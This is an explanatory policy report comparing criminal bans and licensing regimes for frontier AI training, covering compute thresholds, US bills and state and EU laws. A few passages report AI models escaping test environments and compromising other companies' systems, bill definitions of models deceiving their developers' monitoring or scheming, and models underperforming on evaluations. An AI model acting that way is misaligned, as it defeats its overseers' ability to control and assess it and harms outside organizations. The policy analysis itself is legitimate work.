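# Criminal bans and administrative licensing as ways to enforce limits on frontier AI training

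## What is the difference between banning frontier AI training and licensing it?

Frontier AI training is the large-scale computation that produces the most capable AI models. A state can limit it with a criminal ban, which makes the training an offense that courts punish with prison or a fine. It can also require a license, which forbids the training without an agency's permission and lets the agency attach conditions. The two approaches differ mainly in who notices a breach, who decides that it happened, and what the consequences are, and much less in what they forbid.

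### What a frontier training run is

A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through specialized chips and gradually adjusting the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). In law, a frontier training run is the computation that produces a model above a set threshold, often 10^26 operations.

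*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes such a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity receives more scrutiny. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, used 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million.

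Drafters must also decide which computing operations count toward the threshold. California's SB 53, a transparency law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one run in two. The law's definition of "frontier developer" also includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Under such a definition, legal duties can begin on the first day of training.

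Few organizations can train models on this scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, puts the largest publicly known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 operations. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An Epoch researcher told the same outlet that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, so an enforcer would have months at most to interrupt one. The small number of developers helps regulators. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can attempt a frontier run, and only once or twice a year, so a rule based on computation leaves most of the industry alone.

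The number of operations used in training is a proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes a worse one as developers find more efficient methods. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, acknowledge this and would lower the threshold over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects the threshold to rise, so that the rule still covers only a small number of systems. In both cases the threshold has to change. An agency can change it by rule, but a legislature that writes it into a criminal statute has to amend the statute, unless the statute refers to a figure that an agency maintains.

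### Why limit training, and why reserve it to one developer

In the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA, California's legislature justified the law on the grounds that advanced systems could contribute to hacking and biological attacks and that developers could lose control of them. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that rules about releasing models are not enough to address these dangers. A system may improve rapidly during training, so an audit of the finished model comes too late, and someone must be able to stop the run.

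Events of 2026 give the objection some support. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had got into other organizations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments. These incidents all happened during testing, where a rule about release alone has little effect, but they are weaker evidence about what happens halfway through a training run.

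Some proposals go further and reserve frontier training for a single developer. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a multinational consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to train above a threshold, which they suggested in 2023 should be 10^24 operations. Its member states would outlaw such training everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023) supports the same consortium, arguing that one secure project under a global cap on computation would replace a race between corporations.

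The most concrete version is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note from a research organization. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The note argues that even a short monopoly on AGI would let its holder slow down when progress becomes dangerously fast, perhaps for a few months at a time, and would make the model weights easier to guard. It also recognizes that someone could abuse the concentrated power, and that a monopoly would bring slower innovation and more bureaucracy. Its draft treaty stops short of a full monopoly and in effect creates a licensing system. Member countries could still train above 10^27 operations if the project approved and if they accepted oversight to verify that the new model could not meaningfully automate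 AI research.

Hausenloy and colleagues say that they leave aside the legislation needed to enforce their ban. That legislation would have to deal with two very different parties. The sole licensee is the one developer permitted to train frontier models, and an outsider is any person or firm that trains one, or tries to, without a license.

### How each approach works

Five features define the two approaches: what the law forbids, who detects a breach, who decides whether one happened, how sure the decider must be, and what the sanction is.

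A criminal ban makes the training itself a crime. Police and prosecutors look for breaches, often after a tip, because no one has to report to them regularly. A court decides the case, with a jury in serious American cases, and the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious crimes, the prosecutor must also prove a mental state (*mens rea*), which is what the accused knew, intended or disregarded. The penalties are prison for individuals and criminal fines for individuals or companies.

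A licensing regime forbids training a model without permission or outside the terms of that permission. Writers on AI policy also call this approval regulation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defines it as a government framework that clears a product for development, production and marketing, with the US agencies for aviation, medicines and nuclear power as models. For AI, the government could require approval before a developer trains a model, releases its weights, or gives customers access through a programming interface. A law need not use the word "license" to count as licensing. The U.S. Code applies the term to any agency permit, certificate, registration or other form of permission, and "licensing" includes suspending, revoking or placing conditions on that permission.

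A license holder must meet conditions such as reporting to the agency or admitting inspectors, so the agency learns of many breaches from the holder's own reports or from their absence. The agency usually decides first whether a breach is more likely than not to have occurred, and the firm can ask a court to review the decision. The agency can then suspend or revoke the license, or impose a civil penalty, which is a fine without a criminal conviction and often requires no proof of a mental state. The U.S. Senate bill *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), for example, reserves criminal punishment for willful violations but attaches civil penalties to any violation.

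In the United States, the Seventh Amendment limits the agency's power to impose monetary penalties itself, because it protects the right to a jury in many civil cases. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) describes two recent Supreme Court decisions on this limit. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings. But in June 2026 it upheld penalty orders by the Federal Communications Commission. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that the outcomes differed because the securities penalties were enforceable at once and the communications penalties were not.

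Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains that an agency may find liability and assess a penalty without a jury, provided that the duty to pay arises only after a fresh jury trial. An American agency that fined an AI developer might therefore have to win twice, first before its own officials and then before a jury. Both cases concerned money penalties, so neither settles how an agency may suspend a license.

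### The prohibition inside every license

A license has no force unless acting without one is unlawful. Under the U.S. Code, for example, it is "unlawful" to make, possess or use a nuclear reactor "except under and in accordance with a license". The Code backs this prohibition with criminal and civil penalties. Anyone who willfully violates it faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the person meant to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also impose a civil penalty for breaking the same rule or any term of a license, and the civil penalty provision does not mention willfulness.

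On their face, the words "in accordance with" put an operator who ignores the terms of a license under the same prohibition as one who never applied, and either could be sent to prison. The rule for atomic weapons is harsher, since private persons cannot get a license to make them and the minimum sentence in the Code is 25 years.

Choosing between a ban and a licensing system involves two decisions. A legislature has to decide whether anyone can get permission to train frontier AI, and which tools, criminal or administrative, to use against those who train without permission or break the terms of their permission.

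*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, distinguishes "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited for everyone, from "regulated" thresholds, above which it requires a license or monitoring. Four of the proposals give numbers. Those listed under Miotti and Aguirre regulate training above 10^25 operations and prohibit it above 10^27. Scher's regulates training above 10^22 and prohibits it above 10^24, while Al Ramiah's has only a strict limit, at 10^25. A training run of 5×10^26 operations could therefore go ahead under supervision in Miotti's or Aguirre's proposal, but would be illegal in Scher's or Al Ramiah's.

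None of these thresholds determines whether a firm that crosses it will face a prosecutor or an agency. A single law can also combine a ban with licensing. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban the most powerful systems and require government authorization for less powerful ones.

### An invented example: the 120-day run

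In a hypothetical case, a country sets its limit at 10^26 operations. A firm trains a model for 120 days using 5×10^26 operations and expects to earn $2 billion from it. At a steady pace, the run passes the limit at the end of day 24 and reaches its halfway point, 2.5×10^26 operations, at the end of day 60.

In version A, the firm holds a license for a run of this size. One condition requires it to stop at the end of day 60, submit safety test results and wait for consent before continuing. The firm submits nothing and keeps training. In version B, the firm never applied for a license. On day 40, the operator of the data center where it rents chips tells the authorities that a very large cluster is running without a break.

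To keep the approaches separate, the licensing rows below assume that an agency enforces the limits with administrative powers and that violations are not crimes. The criminal rows assume that the state relies on prosecution alone, so in version A an office issues the license but cannot suspend it or fine the holder.

| Version and approach | First suspicion | Next step | Who decides, and how sure they must be | Final sanction |
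|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (license holder), licensing | Test results fail to arrive after day 60 | Agency demands records and suspends the license | Agency, subject to court review; more likely than not | Revocation, civil penalty |
| A (license holder), criminal | Test results fail to arrive after day 60 | Issuing office sends the file to prosecutors, who investigate | Criminal court; beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal fine for the firm, prison for those responsible |
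| B (outsider), licensing | Data-center operator's report on day 40 | Agency orders the firm to stop and asks a court to enforce the order | Agency on the breach, court on enforcement; more likely than not | Civil penalty, court order against further training |
| B (outsider), criminal | Data-center operator's report on day 40 | Police obtain a warrant, search and seize evidence | Criminal court; beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal fine for the firm, prison for those responsible |

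The agency has an easier task than prosecutors in version A. The missing results are a breach whatever the firm's reasons, and if the agency suspends the licence promptly, all further training is unlawful while almost half the run is still to come. Prosecutors with the same evidence must establish who decided to continue and what those people knew, and they may not have finished by day 120, when the model is complete.

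In Version B, the agency can't use its quickest tool, suspending a license, because the firm has none. The agency can order the firm to stop, but a firm that ignored the duty to apply may ignore the order too, and stopping it would then depend on how fast a court acts. Police with a warrant can seize machines on suspicion, long before any conviction. In a state with both criminal and administrative tools, the agency would naturally refer such a case to prosecutors.

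Fines need to be large to matter to a firm that hopes to earn $2 billion. S. 2938, a bill in the U.S. Senate, sets a minimum of $1 million for each day of violation. At that minimum, the 60 days of training after the skipped stop in version A would cost the firm $60 million, or 3 percent of those earnings. A calculating firm would give the fine even less weight, because it would consider the expected sanction, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. Unlike the outsider, which has no license to lose, the license holder also faces revocation, which could cost it much more than the fine because it rules out later frontier runs too.

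## Which bills and laws already take each approach to AI models?

As of early October 2026, Congress has neither banned frontier training nor required a license for it. Three pending bills would regulate frontier models in different ways. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines prison terms with a licensing agency. The FRONTIER Act would license the organizations that check AI developers but leave developers free to train. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would put models through a federal testing program before release and fine developers who avoid it. California, New York and the European Union already have laws, which rely mostly on disclosure requirements and fines.

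### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced this bill on September 3, 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both versions would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill would permanently ban one class of system and temporarily pause a much wider class, with a licensing scheme replacing the pause when it ends.

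The permanent ban would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence. The sponsors later narrowed their definition of the term. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early one-page summary from Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under their September 23 release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the system must exceed human performance across most domains. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet the early definition because they match people at a broad range of tasks. The later wording lets a developer answer that its model still falls short in many fields. Both versions also cover any system capable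 of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government, regardless of how it compares with people on other tasks.

A developer cannot test a model before it exists, so under a ban defined by capability, a firm might learn that it had built a prohibited system only after evaluating it. The Sanders-Casar bill partly addresses this by also restricting "precursor" systems that could help create superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, and prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. In their summary, Sanders and Casar also extend the penalties to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the rules, so enforcers could bring a case before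 a prohibited system was finished.

The pause depends on computation instead, which is far easier to measure. The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines an "advanced" system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, and developers could not deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. Models already on the market could apparently stay there, but their developers could not improve them.

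This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53 and a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. In the hypothetical 120-day run, the firm would cross it on day 3 of training, compared with day 24 for SB 53's threshold. The length of the pause is harder to predict than its scope, because the pause ends when a new cabinet department has its staff and rules in place. An administration that disliked AI development could prolong it just by leaving posts empty.

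After the pause, the bill would become a licensing law. Companies would need government authorization to develop or distribute qualifying models, and each model would need approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times, mentions only approval for deployment. The difference determines whether the licensing rules cover training itself. A developer without authorization who trains a model and keeps it in-house would break the law as soon as a duty to get authorization for development applied, but would not break a law that required approval only for deployment. Tom's Guide is probably the better source because its account is fuller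 and was written after the bill's introduction, while the Associated Press wrote its report as the sponsors unveiled the bill.

In the terms of *How to Catch a GPU*, the pause sets a strict threshold at 10^25 operations that later becomes a regulated one. The ban on superintelligence stays strict for everyone and sets no numerical threshold.

#### Who would be punished, and how

The sponsors describe the penalties as up to 20 years in prison for people and the "corporate death penalty" for entities. Under the reported provisions, prison terms and fines would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals unaffiliated with a company, who violate the law recklessly. Other people could face a ten-year ban from working in the AI industry. A company could lose its authorization to operate, and the government could take its intellectual property and other assets connected with the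 violation, which might include the AI model itself.

It is unclear how literally to take "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk explains it as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Losing authorization to operate may be much milder, if it only means that the company must stop AI work. A start-up that only trains models might not survive either sanction. Google or Meta could keep selling advertising after losing an AI authorization, but not after being dissolved.

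Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The nuclear penalties are harsher, since the minimum sentence for the atomic weapons offense in the U.S. Code is more than 20 years.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a US House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would also create licenses, but for auditors. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and issue the licenses. The bill's full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, and its text is dated July 22, 2026.

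The bill sorts developers by size. It defines a frontier developer much as SB 53 does, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. To count as "large", a frontier developer and its affiliates must also have together taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

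A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. In it, the developer explains which capabilities it would treat as potentially catastrophic, how it tests for them, how it protects its model weights, and how it decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally. The developer has a year from the law's enactment to publish the framework, or 90 days from first qualifying as large, whichever is later. It must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days of making it.

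Every year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor to determine whether it is following its own framework. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. A company that follows a weak framework can still pass this audit, so an independent verification organization must also assess whether very large developers' frameworks, governance and handling of detected risks are adequate.

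#### What counts as safe enough

Mitigation is adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

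Under such a test, a verifier could accept a model that carries a real risk of mass casualties if its expected benefits were large enough. The Sanders–Casar ban, by contrast, makes a superintelligent system illegal regardless of its benefits. The test is also hard to apply, because verifiers would have to compare the probability of an event that has never happened with the value of products that do not yet exist. Two competent organizations could easily reach opposite results.

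The bill has a separate category of "critical safety incident", which includes theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model using deception to evade its developer's monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. Loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face would plausibly qualify, although it was not a catastrophe as the bill defines the term.

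#### Licensing the auditors

An organization that wants to verify frontier developers must apply to the Under Secretary with a plan. The plan must describe the organization's benchmarks, methods, subcontractors, and staff qualifications. It must also explain how the organization will prescribe corrective action, check that developers carry it out, and keep its methods up to date with the technology. The Under Secretary can grant the license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

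The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license upon finding any of several problems, including that its plan was materially misleading, that it has lost its independence, or that technology has made its methods obsolete. The most demanding ground for revocation is that models it has verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The verifier keeps its license in that case only if it identified the problem in a report, recommended an adequate remedy, and can attribute the failure to the developer's refusal to apply that remedy.

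This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems early and in writing. It also places the harshest administrative sanction on them rather than on the developer. The developer faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the bill includes an emergency-order procedure, but the developer has no training license to revoke.

The law would not require the firm in the invented example to get consent before starting its 120-day run, so training without permission would not be a breach. The firm might also be exempt from the duty to publish a framework, because a large developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A start-up that raised $3 billion, spent all of it on training and sold nothing would escape that duty. The size tiers make sense for the handful of established companies the drafters seem to have had in mind, but they are poorly suited to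 catching a new entrant.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the US Senate on September 29, 2025. It would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could not deploy such a system without complying with the program, and the fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

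Hawley's bill and the Sanders–Casar bill cover much the same kind of system. Hawley's bill, S. 2938, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can operate on its own for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban anyone from building such a system, while the program in Hawley's bill would assess whether a developer was getting close to one. The program would also track "adverse AI incidents", which, according to Congress Docket, include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, the risk that adversaries turn a system into a weapon, and "scheming behavior".

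Because the bar applies to deployment, a developer could finish a training run before the government had evaluated the result. The bill requires a plan for a lasting regulatory framework, which must include proposals for earlier controls through continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing. The bill does not establish that monitoring itself. If it were in place, the authorities might notice the outsider's cluster in the invented case without waiting for a data-center operator to report it.

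A $1 million penalty is the minimum under S. 2938 and the maximum under the FRONTIER Act. Only the FRONTIER Act would therefore let a court or agency impose a much smaller penalty for a breach it considered trivial.

### Three ways to keep a threshold current

The bills differ in how their limits can be updated. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the department could adjust the figure of 10^25 operations every year. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of an advanced system by rule, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, and requires a review at least every two years.

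That last choice fits badly with the bill's criteria. The Under Secretary must set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Such advances are usually a reason to lower the threshold. If developers learned to build dangerous models with 3×10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could not cover those models by regulation, and Congress would have to amend the statute.

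There is a reasonable case for a one-way rule, which protects small developers from an agency that keeps extending its reach and gives companies some certainty when they plan a training run. An adjustable threshold raises the stakes for a criminal offense, because changing the number can turn lawful work into a crime. The FRONTIER Act addresses a similar concern by delaying any new threshold for at least 180 days after publication and applying it only to later obligations.

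### What the bills' chances are

All three bills are still in committee. The Senate version of the Sanders–Casar bill and S. 2938 are before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version is before the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Associated Press considers the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, where members have struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules.

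The White House is another obstacle. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, though it includes measures on national security risks, The Standard reports. In June 2026 he also signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Executive Order 14409 binds agencies and does not stop Congress from passing a licensing statute, but it suggests that Trump would veto one. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

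The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Its sponsors can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee. Common Dreams reports that Sanders and Casar want Democrats to make their bill a top priority in the next Congress if the party wins back the House and Senate in the November 2026 midterm elections. In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members urged their leaders to fast-track pending AI oversight bills after AI agents escaped from controlled environments.

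### What existing frontier laws do to violators

The American states that have acted chose civil enforcement. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, the attorney general must seek the penalties in a civil action. Both laws are mainly about safety frameworks and incident reports, and neither imposes prison terms for training a model. California may be moving closer to the FRONTIER Act's approach. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times.

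The European Union's AI Act gives more power to the regulator. A provider whose model passes 10^25 operations in training must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The law presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, so the provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. If the Commission finds that a provider has broken the rules intentionally or negligently, it can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review these fines. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

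This has many of the features of a licensing regime, but a developer does not need the Commission's permission to start training, so the Commission cannot withdraw it.

### Crimes of making a model

Legislators have gone further when a model has a single, plainly harmful purpose. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, creates an offense of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an AI tool made or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Prosecutors would not need to find any images that the tool had produced.

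The words "made or adapted" keep the offense narrow, so a general image generator is not covered merely because some user might misuse it. Someone who fine-tunes that generator on abusive material has adapted it, and commits the offense even without publishing anything. The amount of computation is irrelevant, so a person could commit the crime on a home computer.

The UK government then ran into a problem that any ban on making or possessing models will face. Researchers may commit an offense by testing whether an ordinary model can produce such images. In November 2025 the government proposed amendments that would let it authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. Every licensing law contains a prohibition, and these amendments would similarly add a small licensing scheme to a criminal ban.

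The EU regulates similar systems through administrative law. From December 2, 2026, the AI Act will prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. National regulators enforce the Act's prohibitions, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The two approaches suit different offenders. The AI Act's prohibitions generally concern placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, and the Act largely exempts research before release and purely personal use. A company that sells an abusive image generator has turnover to lose and a regulator to answer to, but a man who builds one at home for himself has no turnover, and a market regulator has little chance of finding him. The UK offense covers him directly. In the EU, the authorities would have to rely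 on member states' criminal laws, which punish the images and in some cases the tools. Outsiders in frontier training fall between the company and the man, because they need far too much hardware to work at home but may have no product, no customers and no dealings with a regulator.

Tennessee's Senate Bill 1493 shows the risk of drafting a criminal ban too broadly. As introduced for the 2026 session, the bill would make it a Class A felony to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide or criminal homicide. The same penalty would apply to training a system to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation, act as a companion, or simulate a human being. A Class A felony in Tennessee carries 15 to 60 years in prison, so the maximum sentence is three times the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

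Few people would object to punishing someone who deliberately trains a system to encourage suicide. The other clauses are easier to object to, because ordinary chatbots offer sympathy as a by-product of general training on human conversation. A prosecutor could argue that every developer knows this and trains its models anyway. A developer could answer that knowing what a model will do is different from training it to do that. A limit on the number of training operations avoids this dispute, since the count doesn't depend on what the developer knew or intended. But it also covers runs that would have produced a harmless model.

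### Most of the texts are hybrids

Very few of these texts take only one approach. The Sanders–Casar bill combines a criminal offense, a licensing agency and forfeiture. The UK text combines a criminal offense with authorization for testers. The FRONTIER Act provides for licenses, but it uses civil penalties against the companies that train the models. The table lists what each text forbids or requires and the consequences of a breach.

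| Text | Act forbidden or duty imposed | Mental state | Who decides | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Making or deploying superintelligence; advanced training during the pause or, later, without authorization | Recklessness, for prison | Criminal court on prison; new department on authorizations and orders | Up to 20 years in prison, forfeiture, industry bans, loss of authorization |
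| FRONTIER Act | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and undergo audits | None in the duty itself | Commerce Department on verifiers' licenses; civil process on penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day; revocation for verifiers |
| S. 2938 | Deploying an advanced system without complying with the evaluation program | None in the duty itself | Civil process | At least $1 million a day |
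| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Failing to publish frameworks or report incidents | None for a missing report | Civil court, on the attorney general's suit | Up to $1 million per violation; in New York, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breaking duties on notice, testing and risk reduction | Intention or negligence, for fines | European Commission, with court review | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
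| EU AI Act, abusive image generators | Supplying or using a prohibited system | Intention or negligence affects the size of the fine | National regulators, with court review | Up to 7 percent of turnover or €35 million |
| UK Crime and Policing Bill | Making, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images | The tool must be made or adapted for that use | Criminal court | Up to five years in prison |
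| Tennessee SB 1493, as introduced | Training AI for listed uses, including emotional support | Knowledge | Criminal court | 15 to 60 years in prison |

None of these bills or laws reserves frontier training for a single developer. The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest, because a department that decides who may develop advanced models could, in principle, authorize only one.

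## What can a licensing agency find out and order before harm occurs?

A licensing agency can learn of a training run before it starts, follow its progress, and stop it over a missed report, without waiting for someone to be hurt or for a court to find a crime. But it depends heavily on what the license holder declares, and it may not know about an unreported computing cluster. No American law yet gives an agency all of these powers over AI training. The FRONTIER Act, the US House bill that would license AI auditors, contains some of them, including a detailed procedure for stopping a model. General administrative law indicates how the rest would work.

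### Applications and notice before a run

The agency has the most influence when a developer applies, because the developer needs its consent and hasn't yet spent money on the run. The agency could require the developer to state the planned number of operations, the number and type of chips, the location of every cluster, the dates, how the model weights will be protected, and the tests due at each stage. In formal hearings, US administrative law generally puts the burden of proof on whoever asks for an order. A developer seeking a license would therefore have to show that it qualified, without the agency having to prove that the run was dangerous.

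The agency can check some of the answers with arithmetic. The firm in the invented example plans 5×10^26 operations in 120 days, or about 5×10^19 a second. If each chip sustains 4×10^14 operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts with cooling, as Nvidia's H100 roughly does, the firm needs about 120,000 chips and 170 megawatts. If it declares only 40,000 chips, either the run will take three times as long or there is another cluster it hasn't declared.

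An application can't tell the agency what the finished model will be able to do. It also says nothing about developers who never apply.

The FRONTIER Act has a much weaker version of this step. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not its chips, sites or planned training runs, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse it. The penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day, or $1.2 million over the 120-day run.

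If one license covers several runs, inspectors could learn from a notice before each run which cluster to watch and when. Reports from data-center operators could provide a cross-check. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a House bill under which AI data centers above 50 megawatts would report their environmental impact to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. Those reports would help locate big sites but not show what the chips were computing. On the assumptions above, a 50-megawatt site holds about 36,000 chips and could pass 10^26 operations in roughly 80 days, so a site just under the reporting threshold could complete a frontier run. The EPA could impose a penalty only once a report was six months late, and by then such a run would be over.

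### Reports and records during a run

A license could require reports after a set amount of computation instead of at fixed dates. In the invented case, the licensee would report after every 10^26 operations, which would be every 24 days, and would include the running total of operations, the latest evaluation results and any security incidents.

The reporting intervals in the FRONTIER Act are better suited to companies that already have models in use. Every three months, a large developer would normally have to summarize the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models. A very large developer's verifier must report at least every six months, so a 120-day training run could start and finish between two reports. But any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk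 of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time.

Evaluation results are the least reliable part of a report. A result showing that a model is dangerous is informative, but a reassuring one may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts or tools, or that the model performed below its ability. A result from day 60 of training also gives limited assurance about day 120, because the model will have had twice as much training by then.

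The agency can use records to check the reports. Under the bill, very large developers and their verifiers must keep unredacted assessments and the supporting material for at least five years. For a training run, routine records would be just as useful, such as job logs for each chip, saved copies of the model, electricity readings and cloud invoices. An inspector could use them to recalculate the total computation without relying on the developer's summary. A firm can falsify its own logs, but it is much harder to make them match a utility's meter readings and a cloud provider's bills. Work on an undeclared cluster would not appear in these records.

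### Inspecting a data center without suspecting a crime

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court has made it easier for regulators to get a warrant than for police. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant had refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant. The Court held that the inspector needed a warrant but did not need a reason to suspect that particular apartment. Reasonable standards for inspecting a whole area, based for example on the age of the buildings, were enough to justify the warrant. A companion case applied the warrant requirement to business premises.

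In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an electrical and plumbing contractor had turned away a workplace-safety inspector. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant if the owner objected, but could get one by showing that the agency had chosen the business under a neutral general plan. An AI agency that inspected every licensed cluster once per training run would have such a plan. The Court also allowed inspectors to get warrants without notifying the business first, so they could still arrive unannounced.

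"Closely regulated" businesses get less protection from warrantless inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld an inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard in which police found stolen vehicles. Inspecting such a business without a warrant is reasonable if the government has a substantial interest, if doing so is necessary to the regulatory scheme, and if the statute adequately replaces the warrant. The statute must tell owners to expect inspections and limit the time, place and scope of those inspections. Inspectors who find evidence of a crime along the way can pass it to prosecutors.

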